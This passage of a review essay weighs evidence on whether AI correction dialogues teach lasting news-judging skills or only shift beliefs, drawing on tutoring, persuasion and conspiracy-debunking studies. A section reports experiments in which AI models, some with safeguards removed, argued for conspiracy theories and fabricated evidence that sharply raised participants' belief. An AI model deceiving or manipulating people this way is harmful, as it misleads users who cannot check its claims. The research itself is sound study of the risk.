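The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the AI adapted its strategies to each person's first answer instead of having them assigned at random. Someone who had already spotted a fake needed no correction, so the AI could ask how they had spotted it, while someone who had fallen for it got counterevidence. People who were already good at detecting fakes may therefore have received more guiding questions, and later done well because of the skill they started with. Consistent with this, guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the dialogue (r = 0.46),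 which they couldn't have affected, than with accuracy after it. The negative correlation during the dialogue doesn't fit this explanation well, but with so few cases it is compatible with no relationship.

These objections weaken the modest claim less than the stronger one. People who had discussed a dozen news items with an AI over a month showed no sign of judging new ones better alone. That study had no control group, but in a trial that did, Jaidka and colleagues found that a chatbot's immediate advantage had disappeared a week later. The month-long study also recorded a decline in accuracy after AI use, but the cause is unidentified. It doesn't show that dialogues can't teach, because its chatbot's task was to lead people to the right answer, and they never had to find the evidence themselves.

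## The case that a dialogue can teach if the person does the work

A chatbot designed to win an argument and one designed to train someone could use the same facts about the same headline. According to the third view of correction dialogues, what people keep afterwards depends on who did the reasoning. In another version of the conversation with the woman who believed the hospital headline, the AI asks her how likely it is to be true and why. She says 80 percent, because of the photograph. The AI asks how she could find out where the photograph came from. She runs an image search, finds the old story about a flu outbreak and lowers her estimate. The AI then points out that she never looked for the story in other outlets, and gives her a second headline to check, with fewer prompts.

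Someone who holds this view can accept most of the evidence for the other two. Facts changed people's minds in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, and people in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues showed no sign of getting better at judging news on their own. One would expect both results if the AI did the checking every time. The third view also has its own prediction: if two groups end up with the same verdict and evidence, but only one has to find and weigh the evidence itself, that group should judge new claims better weeks later.

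### How practice might build a skill

Once the woman has written down 80 percent and a reason, she can compare her reasoning with what she finds. If she had read the verdict first, she might have felt that she knew it all along. Researchers who study AI advice use the term "cognitive forcing" for making people decide before a system helps them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, cite evidence that cognitive forcing makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, and that people dislike being forced to decide first.

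The AI also asked her what she could check, instead of suggesting an image search. She had to recall a method, and psychologists have good evidence that recall strengthens memory. Roediger and Karpicke showed in 2006 that taking memory tests improves long-term retention. Trattner notes that this practice may feel harder at the time.

Recall helps less if she recalls the wrong thing, so she also needs feedback on her own errors. If the feedback points out that she never looked for other coverage, she learns what to do next time, not just that she was wrong about the headline. In experiments by Leder and colleagues, similar feedback improved people's ratings of news posts a week after an inoculation game.

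Finally, the AI gives less help with each headline until she is working alone. Educational psychologists call this temporary support scaffolding and its gradual removal fading. Fading makes the end of practice resemble the situation she is preparing for. It is the least tested of these ideas in research on AI help. In the experiments described below, people had the AI's help throughout practice and then lost all of it at once.

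### Questions and contrasts

Danry's preference for AIs that "ask" goes back to an experiment that preceded the month-long study. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some participants got no feedback, some got explanations from an AI that was always correct, and some got the relevant information as a question. Those who got questions were the best at recognising invalid statements. They also felt more need for information before making up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

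Participants could see the questions while they judged, so the experiment shows that questions can help people think, but not that people think better once the questions stop. The reported gain was also on invalid statements, and someone who had merely become more suspicious of every argument would also improve on those. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* nevertheless offers the technique to designers as an example to follow, with a warning that measures against overreliance can backfire.

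In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina found that every kind of AI help they tried improved people's decisions while they had it. People also learned when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to draw the conclusion themselves. When the AI gave a recommendation along with the explanation, they did not get better at the task, although the explanation contained facts they could have learned from.

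Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people could learn even when the AI gave its answer. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors with other people. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the benefits of pilates for her. A contrastive explanation addresses the mistake the reader is likely to be making. It starts with resistance training, the answer many people would give, and explains that it may build more muscle than pilates but does less for flexibility.

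Each participant judged five characters alone, fourteen with one kind of help, and then five more alone. People who had read contrastive explanations got 47 percent of the last five right, compared with 39 percent for those who had read ordinary explanations and 32 percent for those who had practised without AI. The 8-point difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant and amounted to about a third of a standard deviation.

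The 15-point advantage over practice without AI is less certain. The paper describes no feedback for the group without AI, so those participants may have repeated the same mistakes fourteen times. The researchers also removed people who scored below 20 percent, but only from the groups with AI, which would raise those groups' averages.

Another group chose an exercise first and then saw a contrastive explanation that addressed their choice. They got 43 percent right on the final test, which was not reliably different from either kind of explanation given in advance. The most successful group saw the AI's answer before choosing. These results are evidence against the view that an AI has to withhold its answer to teach. They fit better with the idea that people learn by comparing their own reasoning with better reasoning, which they can do silently while reading an answer and may not do even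 when they have to answer a question.

The contrastive explanations didn't make people better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation.

### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics classes

The best-known evidence for the third view comes from a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics. There were four sessions of 90 minutes. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three kinds of practice:

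- Some classes had a plain chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and helped in whatever way a student asked.
- Others had a tutor that ran on the same model. Its instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, give hints and never give the full solution. They also contained the correct solution and common mistakes, which teachers had supplied.
- The control classes had only their textbooks and notes.

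During practice, students in the control classes earned 28 percent of the available marks, those with the plain chatbot about 42 percent, and those with the tutor about 65 percent. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points below the control classes (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 10 points below), and those who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points below (about 3 points below to 2 above).

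The researchers think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, shows that students most often just asked the chatbot for the answer. This was a poor strategy even for practice, because the chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer. Students with the tutor sent more messages, and more of them attempted the problem or asked for help with a step.

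The chatbot's wrong answers could also have caused some of the harm. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so a simple comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when the chatbot had been unreliable on the matching practice problem, and found no clear sign of this for errors of logic. Their estimates imply that roughly two-thirds of the harm would have remained if the chatbot had made no errors. But the confidence interval for that remaining harm includes zero, so copying is a likely but unproven explanation.

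The tutor's hints prevented most or all of the loss, but its students did no better on the exam than the control classes, despite earning more than twice their marks during practice. The interval is consistent with at most a small gain. Everyone practised, so the trial can't show how much any group learned compared with doing nothing. The exam also came minutes after practice, and every problem closely resembled a practice problem, so it tested only near transfer.

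One experiment suggests that AI help can teach some mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than people with none, and the researchers detected no difference between the two kinds of help.

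### Letting people choose how much help to take

A tutor that refuses to give answers can frustrate weaker students, and others may get around it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) therefore left the full answer available and tried to influence how often people asked for it. Their 704 participants practised fraction problems. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the solution only if someone explicitly asked for it. Everyone, including a group without AI, saw the correct solution after each problem.

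Some participants also received a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. These participants asked for full answers less often. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they got about 66 percent right, compared with 60 percent for those who had used the AI without the messages.

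The difference was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test, but the ordinary 95 percent interval just includes no effect. The group without AI got 65 percent right. As with the Turkish tutor, the better design seems to have brought AI users up to the level of people who practised alone, but not beyond it.

The researchers also tried giving people fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. This made them use the assistant less, but it didn't improve their test scores.

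In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried training the students instead of changing the chatbot. In a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran, one group practised without AI, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after learning rules such as asking for reasoning instead of answers, requesting one step at a time and checking its output. All the students took a final exam without help two weeks after the last quiz. This is the only one of these AI experiments with a delayed test.

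The guided students averaged 70 percent on the exam, and the other two groups averaged 56. But only 37 students remained in the analysis, and the intervals for both differences include zero. The researchers assigned students to groups by hand to balance their earlier scores, not at random, and then moved four students between the AI groups based on how they had actually used the chatbot. The gap could therefore partly reflect differences between the students themselves.

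The table shows average scores on the final unaided test in the four experiments that compared two kinds of AI help against practice without AI. The figures for Maier and colleagues leave out the groups that earned fewer points for using help.

| Experiment | AI help designed to make people think | Ordinary AI help | Practice without AI | Timing of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 47% | 39% | 32% | Same session |
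| Bastani and colleagues | 32% | 27% | 32% | Same session |
| Maier and colleagues | 67% | 62% | 65% | Same session |
| Amanlou and colleagues | 70% | 56% | 56% | Two weeks after the last quiz |

In every row, the more demanding kind of AI help led to better unaided scores than the ordinary kind. It clearly beat practice without AI in only one experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, and that comparison is doubtful. So the evidence is fairly good that the design of AI help can prevent a loss in unaided performance, but much weaker that practising with an AI teaches more than practising without one.

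### Learning to check without AI

These experiments don't show whether people can learn to judge news at all. Training without AI provides some evidence that they can, and a rough idea of how long it takes.

Lateral reading is the obvious skill to teach. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, whose work Trattner cites, observed it in professional fact-checkers, who soon left an unfamiliar website, while historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its contents. The method is easy to describe, but using it means deciding what to search for, which results to open, and which to believe. In the Althea experiment, the people who searched the web themselves did best on new claims, though that comparison had serious weaknesses.

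The largest test of sustained teaching took place in Bihar, one of India's least developed states. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) covered 583 villages and over 13,500 adolescents aged 13 to 18. The four-month curriculum aimed to shift norms as well as build skills (American University, *Sumitra Badrinathan, Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025).

According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website with political science teaching materials, students in the programme became significantly better at telling true health information from false. The improvement was still there four months later. It also extended to political misinformation, which counts as far transfer on Trattner's scale. The students' parents also seem to have become better at telling true from false. Because the researchers measured discernment, suspicion alone is unlikely to explain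 these results.

An earlier experiment suggests that a single lesson is not enough. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), a study of 1,224 people in India, tested an hour of in-person media literacy training during the 2019 elections. PoliSciData concludes that short, one-off training may do little on average, and may even backfire among partisans when a false claim suits their side.

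The two experiments differed in more than length, so length alone may not explain why four months of teaching worked and an hour apparently did not. The four-month Bihar programme taught adolescents mainly about health, in classes that a state government agency supported, while the hour-long one concerned political claims during an election. The longer programme also combined several things, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. Badrinathan told Schoenberger, who wrote about the study for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that the next experiment, in Brazilian schools, would compare two ways of teaching media literacy to find out why such programmes work. Still, if a lasting skill takes anything like a school term to build, even a well-designed dialogue of a few minutes is unlikely to produce much of it.

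### From fractions to headlines

Most of the AI evidence for this view comes from mathematics and other coursework, where practice has advantages it lacks in judging news. A fractions problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and the same procedure works on the next one. Checking a headline requires outside evidence, and knowing how to trace a photograph to its source won't help someone spot a misused statistic. Students also expect a lesson, and in Turkey both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

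Designs that demand more of the user have had disappointing results on factual claims. Neither the guided version of Althea nor the evidence-first AI in the study of health claims showed an advantage over its simpler counterpart on new claims, and a Socratic chatbot in another trial produced no lasting gain.

A defender of the view could reply that these people answered questions without practising the skill. This may be true, since asking a question does not guarantee that the person will do the work. If the AI asks the woman which details she could verify, she can type "the photo" and wait for it to continue. Trattner warns against assuming that more activity means more learning. The activity has to make people perform or rehearse something they will need later. In the statistics course, even the students whose chats counted as guided often skipped the harder parts. They asked for reasoning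 over answers in all of these chats, but critically evaluated what the AI said in only 41 percent and actively practised in 26 percent.

But the reply can also excuse any failure, because anyone who didn't learn can be said not to have done the work. To test the view, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as doing the work, such as running a search and opening two independent sources. They would also have to randomly assign people to a dialogue that requires these steps or one that does the steps for them, and record what people actually do. Together with that record, a delayed test on new claims could show whether people who didn't learn had failed to practise or had practised without learning.

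People would also have to tolerate such a dialogue. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have learning modes that emphasise guiding questions, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour usually wants to know whether it is true. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the AI's explanation felt less competent and less free to make their own choices than people who saw a contrastive explanation straight away.

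## Does a lasting change of belief show learning?

In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Two months later, participants still believed those theories much less than they had at the start. Defenders of the evidence-based view take this persistence as a sign that people understood the evidence. Sceptics reply that a belief can last for reasons unrelated to understanding.

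### What persistence can rule out

Attitudes tend to last longer when people have weighed the arguments for them, and the argument from persistence relies on this. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) adds that such people tend to defend their new attitude better when someone argues against it. Sheen expects conversation to encourage hard thinking, because people have to put their views into words and answer objections.

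Persistence also makes it unlikely that people lowered a rating just to please the researchers or because they weren't paying attention, since they would have little reason to give a similar answer months later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, use this point to defend their results on British political issues, where part of the AI's effect was still detectable after five to ten months. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, draw a stronger conclusion from changes in people's moral judgements that lasted two weeks, which they say suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement".

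A lasting change of belief need not come from careful thought, even if careful thought helps changes last. Suppose 80 percent of changes based on careful thought last two months, compared with 40 percent of changes based on trust. If both kinds were equally common at first, a third of the changes that lasted would be based on trust. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI dialogues.

The woman who discussed the hospital headline could easily remember that it was false long after forgetting why. Her new belief might also last simply because the story drops out of the news and her friends never mention it again. Or she might remember the rating she gave last time and repeat it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that people who trust a chatbot without knowing how it produces its claims may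 be deferring to a machine's authority, and that ratings before and after a conversation can't reveal this. Beliefs formed through such deference can be sincere and permanent, like the many beliefs most people hold for life because an encyclopaedia or a teacher told them so.

A change of belief that fades also doesn't show that people failed to understand. A student who followed a proof in May may have forgotten it by August.

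If changes of belief last because people understand the evidence, changes based on evidence should outlast those based on stories or emotion, and people who remember the evidence should keep more of the change. True conclusions should also last better than false ones, at least if people understand the evidence well enough to notice when it is bad. If beliefs last mainly through trust, habit or a lack of challenge, these differences should be small or absent.

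### An AI that argues for either side

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI must argue for something true to change a belief. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, they allowed the AI to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

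The table shows how far belief moved on average.

| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first experiment, people's belief in their theory started at about 55. It fell to about 43 among those who heard the case against the theory and rose to about 69 among those who heard the case for it. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. After the standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, that confidence rose to 99 percent.

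People also rated the AI that promoted the theory more favourably. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. That difference is small, and in the second experiment it was not quite statistically significant.

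A change of belief can't by itself show that someone can tell good arguments from bad. Many of these people changed their beliefs a lot after hearing invented evidence, and you couldn't tell from the size of the change which AI they had talked to. This is consistent with the finding that dialogues without facts achieve little. It suggests that people respond to what looks like evidence and have no good way to check it during a short conversation. Even someone who would have caught the fabrications with a search engine and half an hour might have believed them.

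Hackenburg and Wagner's team found something similar in political conversations, where accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot.

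Telling the AI to be accurate made its arguments for the conspiracy roughly two-thirds less effective and left its arguments against it about as effective as before. The share of false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 23 to 6 percent. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the AI was told to argue for a theory accurately, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it still had 64 percent of its earlier effect, because it could arrange true facts in a misleading way. GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues tested without an instruction to be accurate, mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. In these cases, limits on what the AI would say were people's main protection, and their own ability to recognize misleading arguments protected them much less.

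Some results suggest that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The case against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case for it made them only slightly more willing. People may have kept some doubts that their ratings did not capture, or they may be more careful about what they say in public.

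Straight after the conversation, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversation. The participant who believed in chemtrails dropped from 99 to 10. The reversal is encouraging, but it is as ambiguous as the original change. These people may have recognised better evidence, or they may have sided with the latest source, especially after being told that the earlier one was unreliable.

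The researchers had to correct everyone immediately, so no one knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted as long as true ones. Experiments on moral questions come closest to an answer, because researchers can push people in opposite directions without leaving them with a factual error. Lyu and Kim's team had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from rules that people must not break, and the other argued for whatever had the best overall consequences. Each chatbot moved people towards the view it argued for, and both changes were still detectable two weeks later. By then, the gap between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on rule-based judgement and from 0.98 to 0.73 on judgement by consequences.

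Lyu and colleagues are right that this is more than politeness. The result shows that a lasting change need not be towards any particular answer. But it doesn't show that people failed to think, because a person can understand a good argument for either outlook. Participants also judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the conclusions they reached with the AI.

In a smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss everyday wrongs with a chatbot, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was severe and for severity when it was lenient. Ratings moved in both directions, and both changes were still present two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Participants rated this chatbot no more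 convincing than one that made neutral conversation, and the researchers infer that they did not notice its influence. If so, people kept these changes without knowingly weighing the arguments for them. However, the ratings are only indirect evidence of what people noticed.

### Whether reasons outlast stories

Sheen's thesis compares how long the effects of different kinds of argument last. In its first study, 632 Americans rated their support for legal markets in kidneys on a nine-point scale. Most then talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for legalisation in one of four ways, by appealing to social benefits, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. A control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own view. Participants rated their support again immediately afterwards and after one, seven and eighteen weeks, by which time 350 remained.

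Support rose by an average of just over half a point immediately after the conversation, whether the chatbot used reasoned arguments (benefits and duty) or intuitive ones (emotion and stories). The table gives each group's average change from its starting point, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The figure for stories in the first column is calculated from the thesis's test statistic.

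| Kind of argument | Immediately | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to society | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Moral duty | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotion | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Story | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |

Sheen found no significant difference between the four kinds of argument in how much change remained, but still concludes that only stories worked at seven weeks. The evidence for that conclusion is very weak. At seven weeks, stories just reached significance (p = 0.045) and benefits just missed it (p = 0.08), with effects of almost the same size. By eighteen weeks, the argument from benefits was marginally ahead. If only stories had lasted, that would be a problem for anyone who treats a lasting change of belief as evidence of understanding.

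It is also doubtful whether any of the change lasted eighteen weeks. The chatbot groups combined were still about a third of a point above their starting level by then, but they did not differ significantly from the control group at either seven or eighteen weeks. Sheen attributes the persistence to active thinking during the conversation, but the study couldn't test this because no group read the same arguments without a conversation.

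The thesis therefore doesn't show that stories outlast reasons, but it also doesn't find the reverse, which the understanding reading predicts. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 American adults talked to an AI about either immigration or a neutral topic. The immigration conversation was emotional and encouraged them to see things from another person's perspective. Five weeks later, 30 to 40 percent of its effect on their attitudes remained, which is close to what researchers have found for political conversations full of facts.

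### How much remains after a month or more

The largest of those studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models with 76,977 British participants. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to persuade. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments in which chatbots promoted election candidates, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

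The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had the longest follow-up. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, who included elite debaters and professional canvassers, fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had thought that the AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less chance to evaluate its claims. If so, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, but it did not. Because so little of either effect remained, this is weak evidence about how people had processed the arguments.

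Changes in factual beliefs seem to last better. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed myths about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Some discussed their strongest myth with an AI, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and some chatted with an AI about something else. Immediately afterwards, belief in the myth was 36.6 points lower after the AI dialogue than after the unrelated chat. Two months later the gap was 20.0 points, partly because belief had also fallen in the unrelated-chat group.

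| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | About 5 weeks | 49% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Myths about psychology | 2 months | About 55% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Immigration | 5 weeks | 30–40% |
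| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

In these studies, retention varies more with the subject than with the conversation style. This could be because evidence can settle a factual question, while political opinions also depend on values that evidence doesn't change. The results fit equally well with the explanation that beliefs last when nobody challenges them. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will keep hearing opposing arguments over the next month, but few people argue publicly that we use only a tenth of our brains.

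After two months, the AI's lead over the textbook had shrunk only from about 10 points to 8, but it was no longer statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from roughly −1 to 17). Corbett and Tangen suggest that the early lead may therefore have come from an easy, fluent conversation rather than from deeper thought. The data don't show that the two groups converged, so they give little reason to prefer either explanation.

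### Recall, explanation and resistance

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies of AI persuasion almost exclusively report outcomes such as attitude change, without measuring the thinking that led to them. Researchers could separate the two readings by adding three tests to the usual delayed rating.

**Recall.** Two weeks after the conversation, a researcher asks the woman, without hints, why the hospital headline was false, and compares her answer with the transcript. If she remembers only that "the AI said so", her lasting change of belief doesn't rest on the evidence. If she recalls the reasons correctly, the result is less conclusive, since she might be repeating them without ever having thought about them.

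The researcher can test whether she can explain the evidence in her own words by asking about something the AI never discussed, such as how strong the case against the headline would be if the photograph really had come from that hospital. Someone who understands the evidence can say that the case would be weaker but the ordinary admission figures would still count against the headline. This is harder for someone who has memorised a list of reasons.

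**Resistance to a misleading argument.** A second AI tries to win her back with a bad argument, for example that other outlets ignored the story because they were covering it up. Holding firm doesn't by itself show understanding, because a stubborn person would do the same. Other participants should therefore hear a sound objection, such as that the first AI had misread the admission figures. People who understand the evidence should be moved more by the sound objection than by the bad argument. Including true headlines in a test similarly helps distinguish people who can spot false ones from people who distrust all headlines.

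Only Sheen's second study measured delayed recall. In it, 867 people either talked to GPT-4o about kidney markets or free trade, or wrote down their own views. The chatbot told them why their own party supported the policy or why the opposing party was against it. A week later, 678 of them returned and tried to write down a specific argument they had heard, and researchers coded how well they remembered the conversation. Among those who had talked to the chatbot, accurate recall was unrelated to how far their attitude had moved (r = −0.01). People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more (r = 0.12), but vividness accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in attitude change.

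One would expect this if a change in attitude can last after people forget the arguments that produced it. But the test was weak, because the chatbot's arguments were about what political parties think, so there was less evidence to remember than in a dialogue about a false headline. After a week, the chatbot groups' change also no longer differed significantly from the control group's, so there was little lasting change for recall to explain.

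Other studies have come close to testing people's ability to explain. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that persuaded participants most often cited the AI's factual arguments. This shows what they found convincing, but not whether they could assess it. Corbett and Tangen asked people how confident they were that they could explain the topic, but did not ask them to explain it. The AI dialogue produced more confidence than the textbook passage (76 against 63 out of 100). The highest rating, 80, came from people who had chatted about subjects such as cats, dogs and firefighters, so confidence depends on more than mastering difficult evidence. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, more than a thousand people wrote mock posts about their theory in their own words before and after the conversation. The researchers scored only which side each post took and how likely people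 were to share it, but they could still score the reasons people gave.

None of these studies tested whether people who had received a truthful correction could later resist a misleading argument. The second conversation in the conspiracy experiments was not such a test, because people who have been misled should accept a good correction. It is also unclear how much thinking harder about a message helps people resist later persuasion. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada that did not involve AI, found no clear evidence that it helps, though its methods of making people think may have been too weak.

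A resistance test would require researchers to mislead people on purpose, which is partly why it is missing. One acceptable way to do this, used in the conspiracy experiments, is to warn participants beforehand that information might be inaccurate and give them a full correction before they leave. To measure whether false beliefs last for weeks, researchers could use invented events in a fictional town, so that participants who stay misled come to no harm.

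## Does the effect reach claims that were never discussed?

The most direct test of whether a correction dialogue teaches is to ask people about claims the AI never mentioned. Some researchers have argued people out of one conspiracy theory and later asked them about others. Others have had people check news items with a chatbot and judge new items a week or more later. The conspiracy experiments gave more encouraging results, but most of their follow-up questions couldn't show whether people had become better judges or only more doubtful.

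### Other conspiracy theories

In the first experiment of the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, 774 people rated their belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after talking to an AI. One group discussed a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, which the AI tried to debunk, and the other chatted about something else. The researchers used a language model to identify any of the 15 that matched the person's own theory, and left those out. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.05 points out of 100 in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 points in the other group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

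The change was small partly because many participants had never believed most of the 15 theories. Among the theories that people had rated above 50 at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the dialogue group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean. The difference of about 6 points is roughly a third of the effect on the theory people had discussed. At two months the difference was 5.3 points (confidence interval 2.3 to 8.4).

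This is good evidence that the dialogue affected more than one belief. But all 15 theories were false, so people who had become more doubtful of every conspiracy theory would have produced the same result. The researchers also included three real conspiracies, involving MK-Ultra, the tobacco industry and Operation Northwoods, a rejected American military plan to stage attacks and blame Cuba. Discernment, the gap between average belief in the true theories and in the false ones, improved by 1.46 points more in the dialogue group than in the control group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (interval −0.04 to 2.95, p = 0.056).

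A rough calculation suggests that much of the effect was general doubt. Relative to the control group, belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points. If the gap between belief in true and false conspiracies widened by only about 1.5 points, belief in the true ones must have fallen by around 3. This is approximate because the two figures come from different analyses. Costello and colleagues also suggest that people may have answered the true items carelessly because those items appeared in a block of mostly false ones, which could hide a real gain in discernment. It is hard to tell whether this happened with only three true items.

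### Events that had not happened yet

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used a stricter kind of new claim. They asked people about events that happened after the dialogue, so the dialogue could not have covered them.

Their first experiment began three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024. Some participants discussed their suspicions with Google's Gemini, which was given facts from news reports and told to debunk those suspicions. Others read a list of 15 facts or debated cats and dogs with the AI. The dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did. Two months later, after another gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, the researchers asked returning participants about the new incident.

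The researchers ran a second experiment a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. The immediate effect was similar, at about 7.5 points. Later that month, a man attacked a Mormon church in Michigan, and in October the researchers asked participants about that attack. They also asked about five general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that small secret groups control world politics.

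| | 2024 study, first experiment | Trump study | Kirk study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered | Yes | No | Yes, including the follow-up |
| Believers in the first session | 774 | 472 | 1,042 |
| Believers who returned | 529 at two months | 270 | 872 |
| New claims | Popular conspiracy theories | Second attempt on Trump's life | Church attack; general conspiracy beliefs |
| Dialogue group compared with the others | 5.3 points lower on theories they had believed | About half the odds of a conspiratorial answer | Church attack: 0.5 points lower, not significant. General beliefs: 3.3 points lower, barely significant |

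The abstract of the 2025 preprint, also titled *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, covers only the Trump study and reports that treated people were "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about the second attempt. The August 2026 paper, which adds the Kirk study, refers to "suggestive evidence" that appears in only some analyses.

The later wording is more accurate, even for the Trump study alone. The 2026 paper gives odds ratios of 0.52 for the belief that only a powerful few would know the truth about the second attempt and 0.48 for the belief that the truth would be hidden from most people. Halving the odds reduces the probability by less than half. If 60 percent of the control group gave a conspiratorial answer, an odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that 43 percent of the dialogue group did. The preprint's abstract mentions a sample of 789,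 which includes people who had no conspiracy theory to debunk. The follow-up result comes from the 270 believers who returned.

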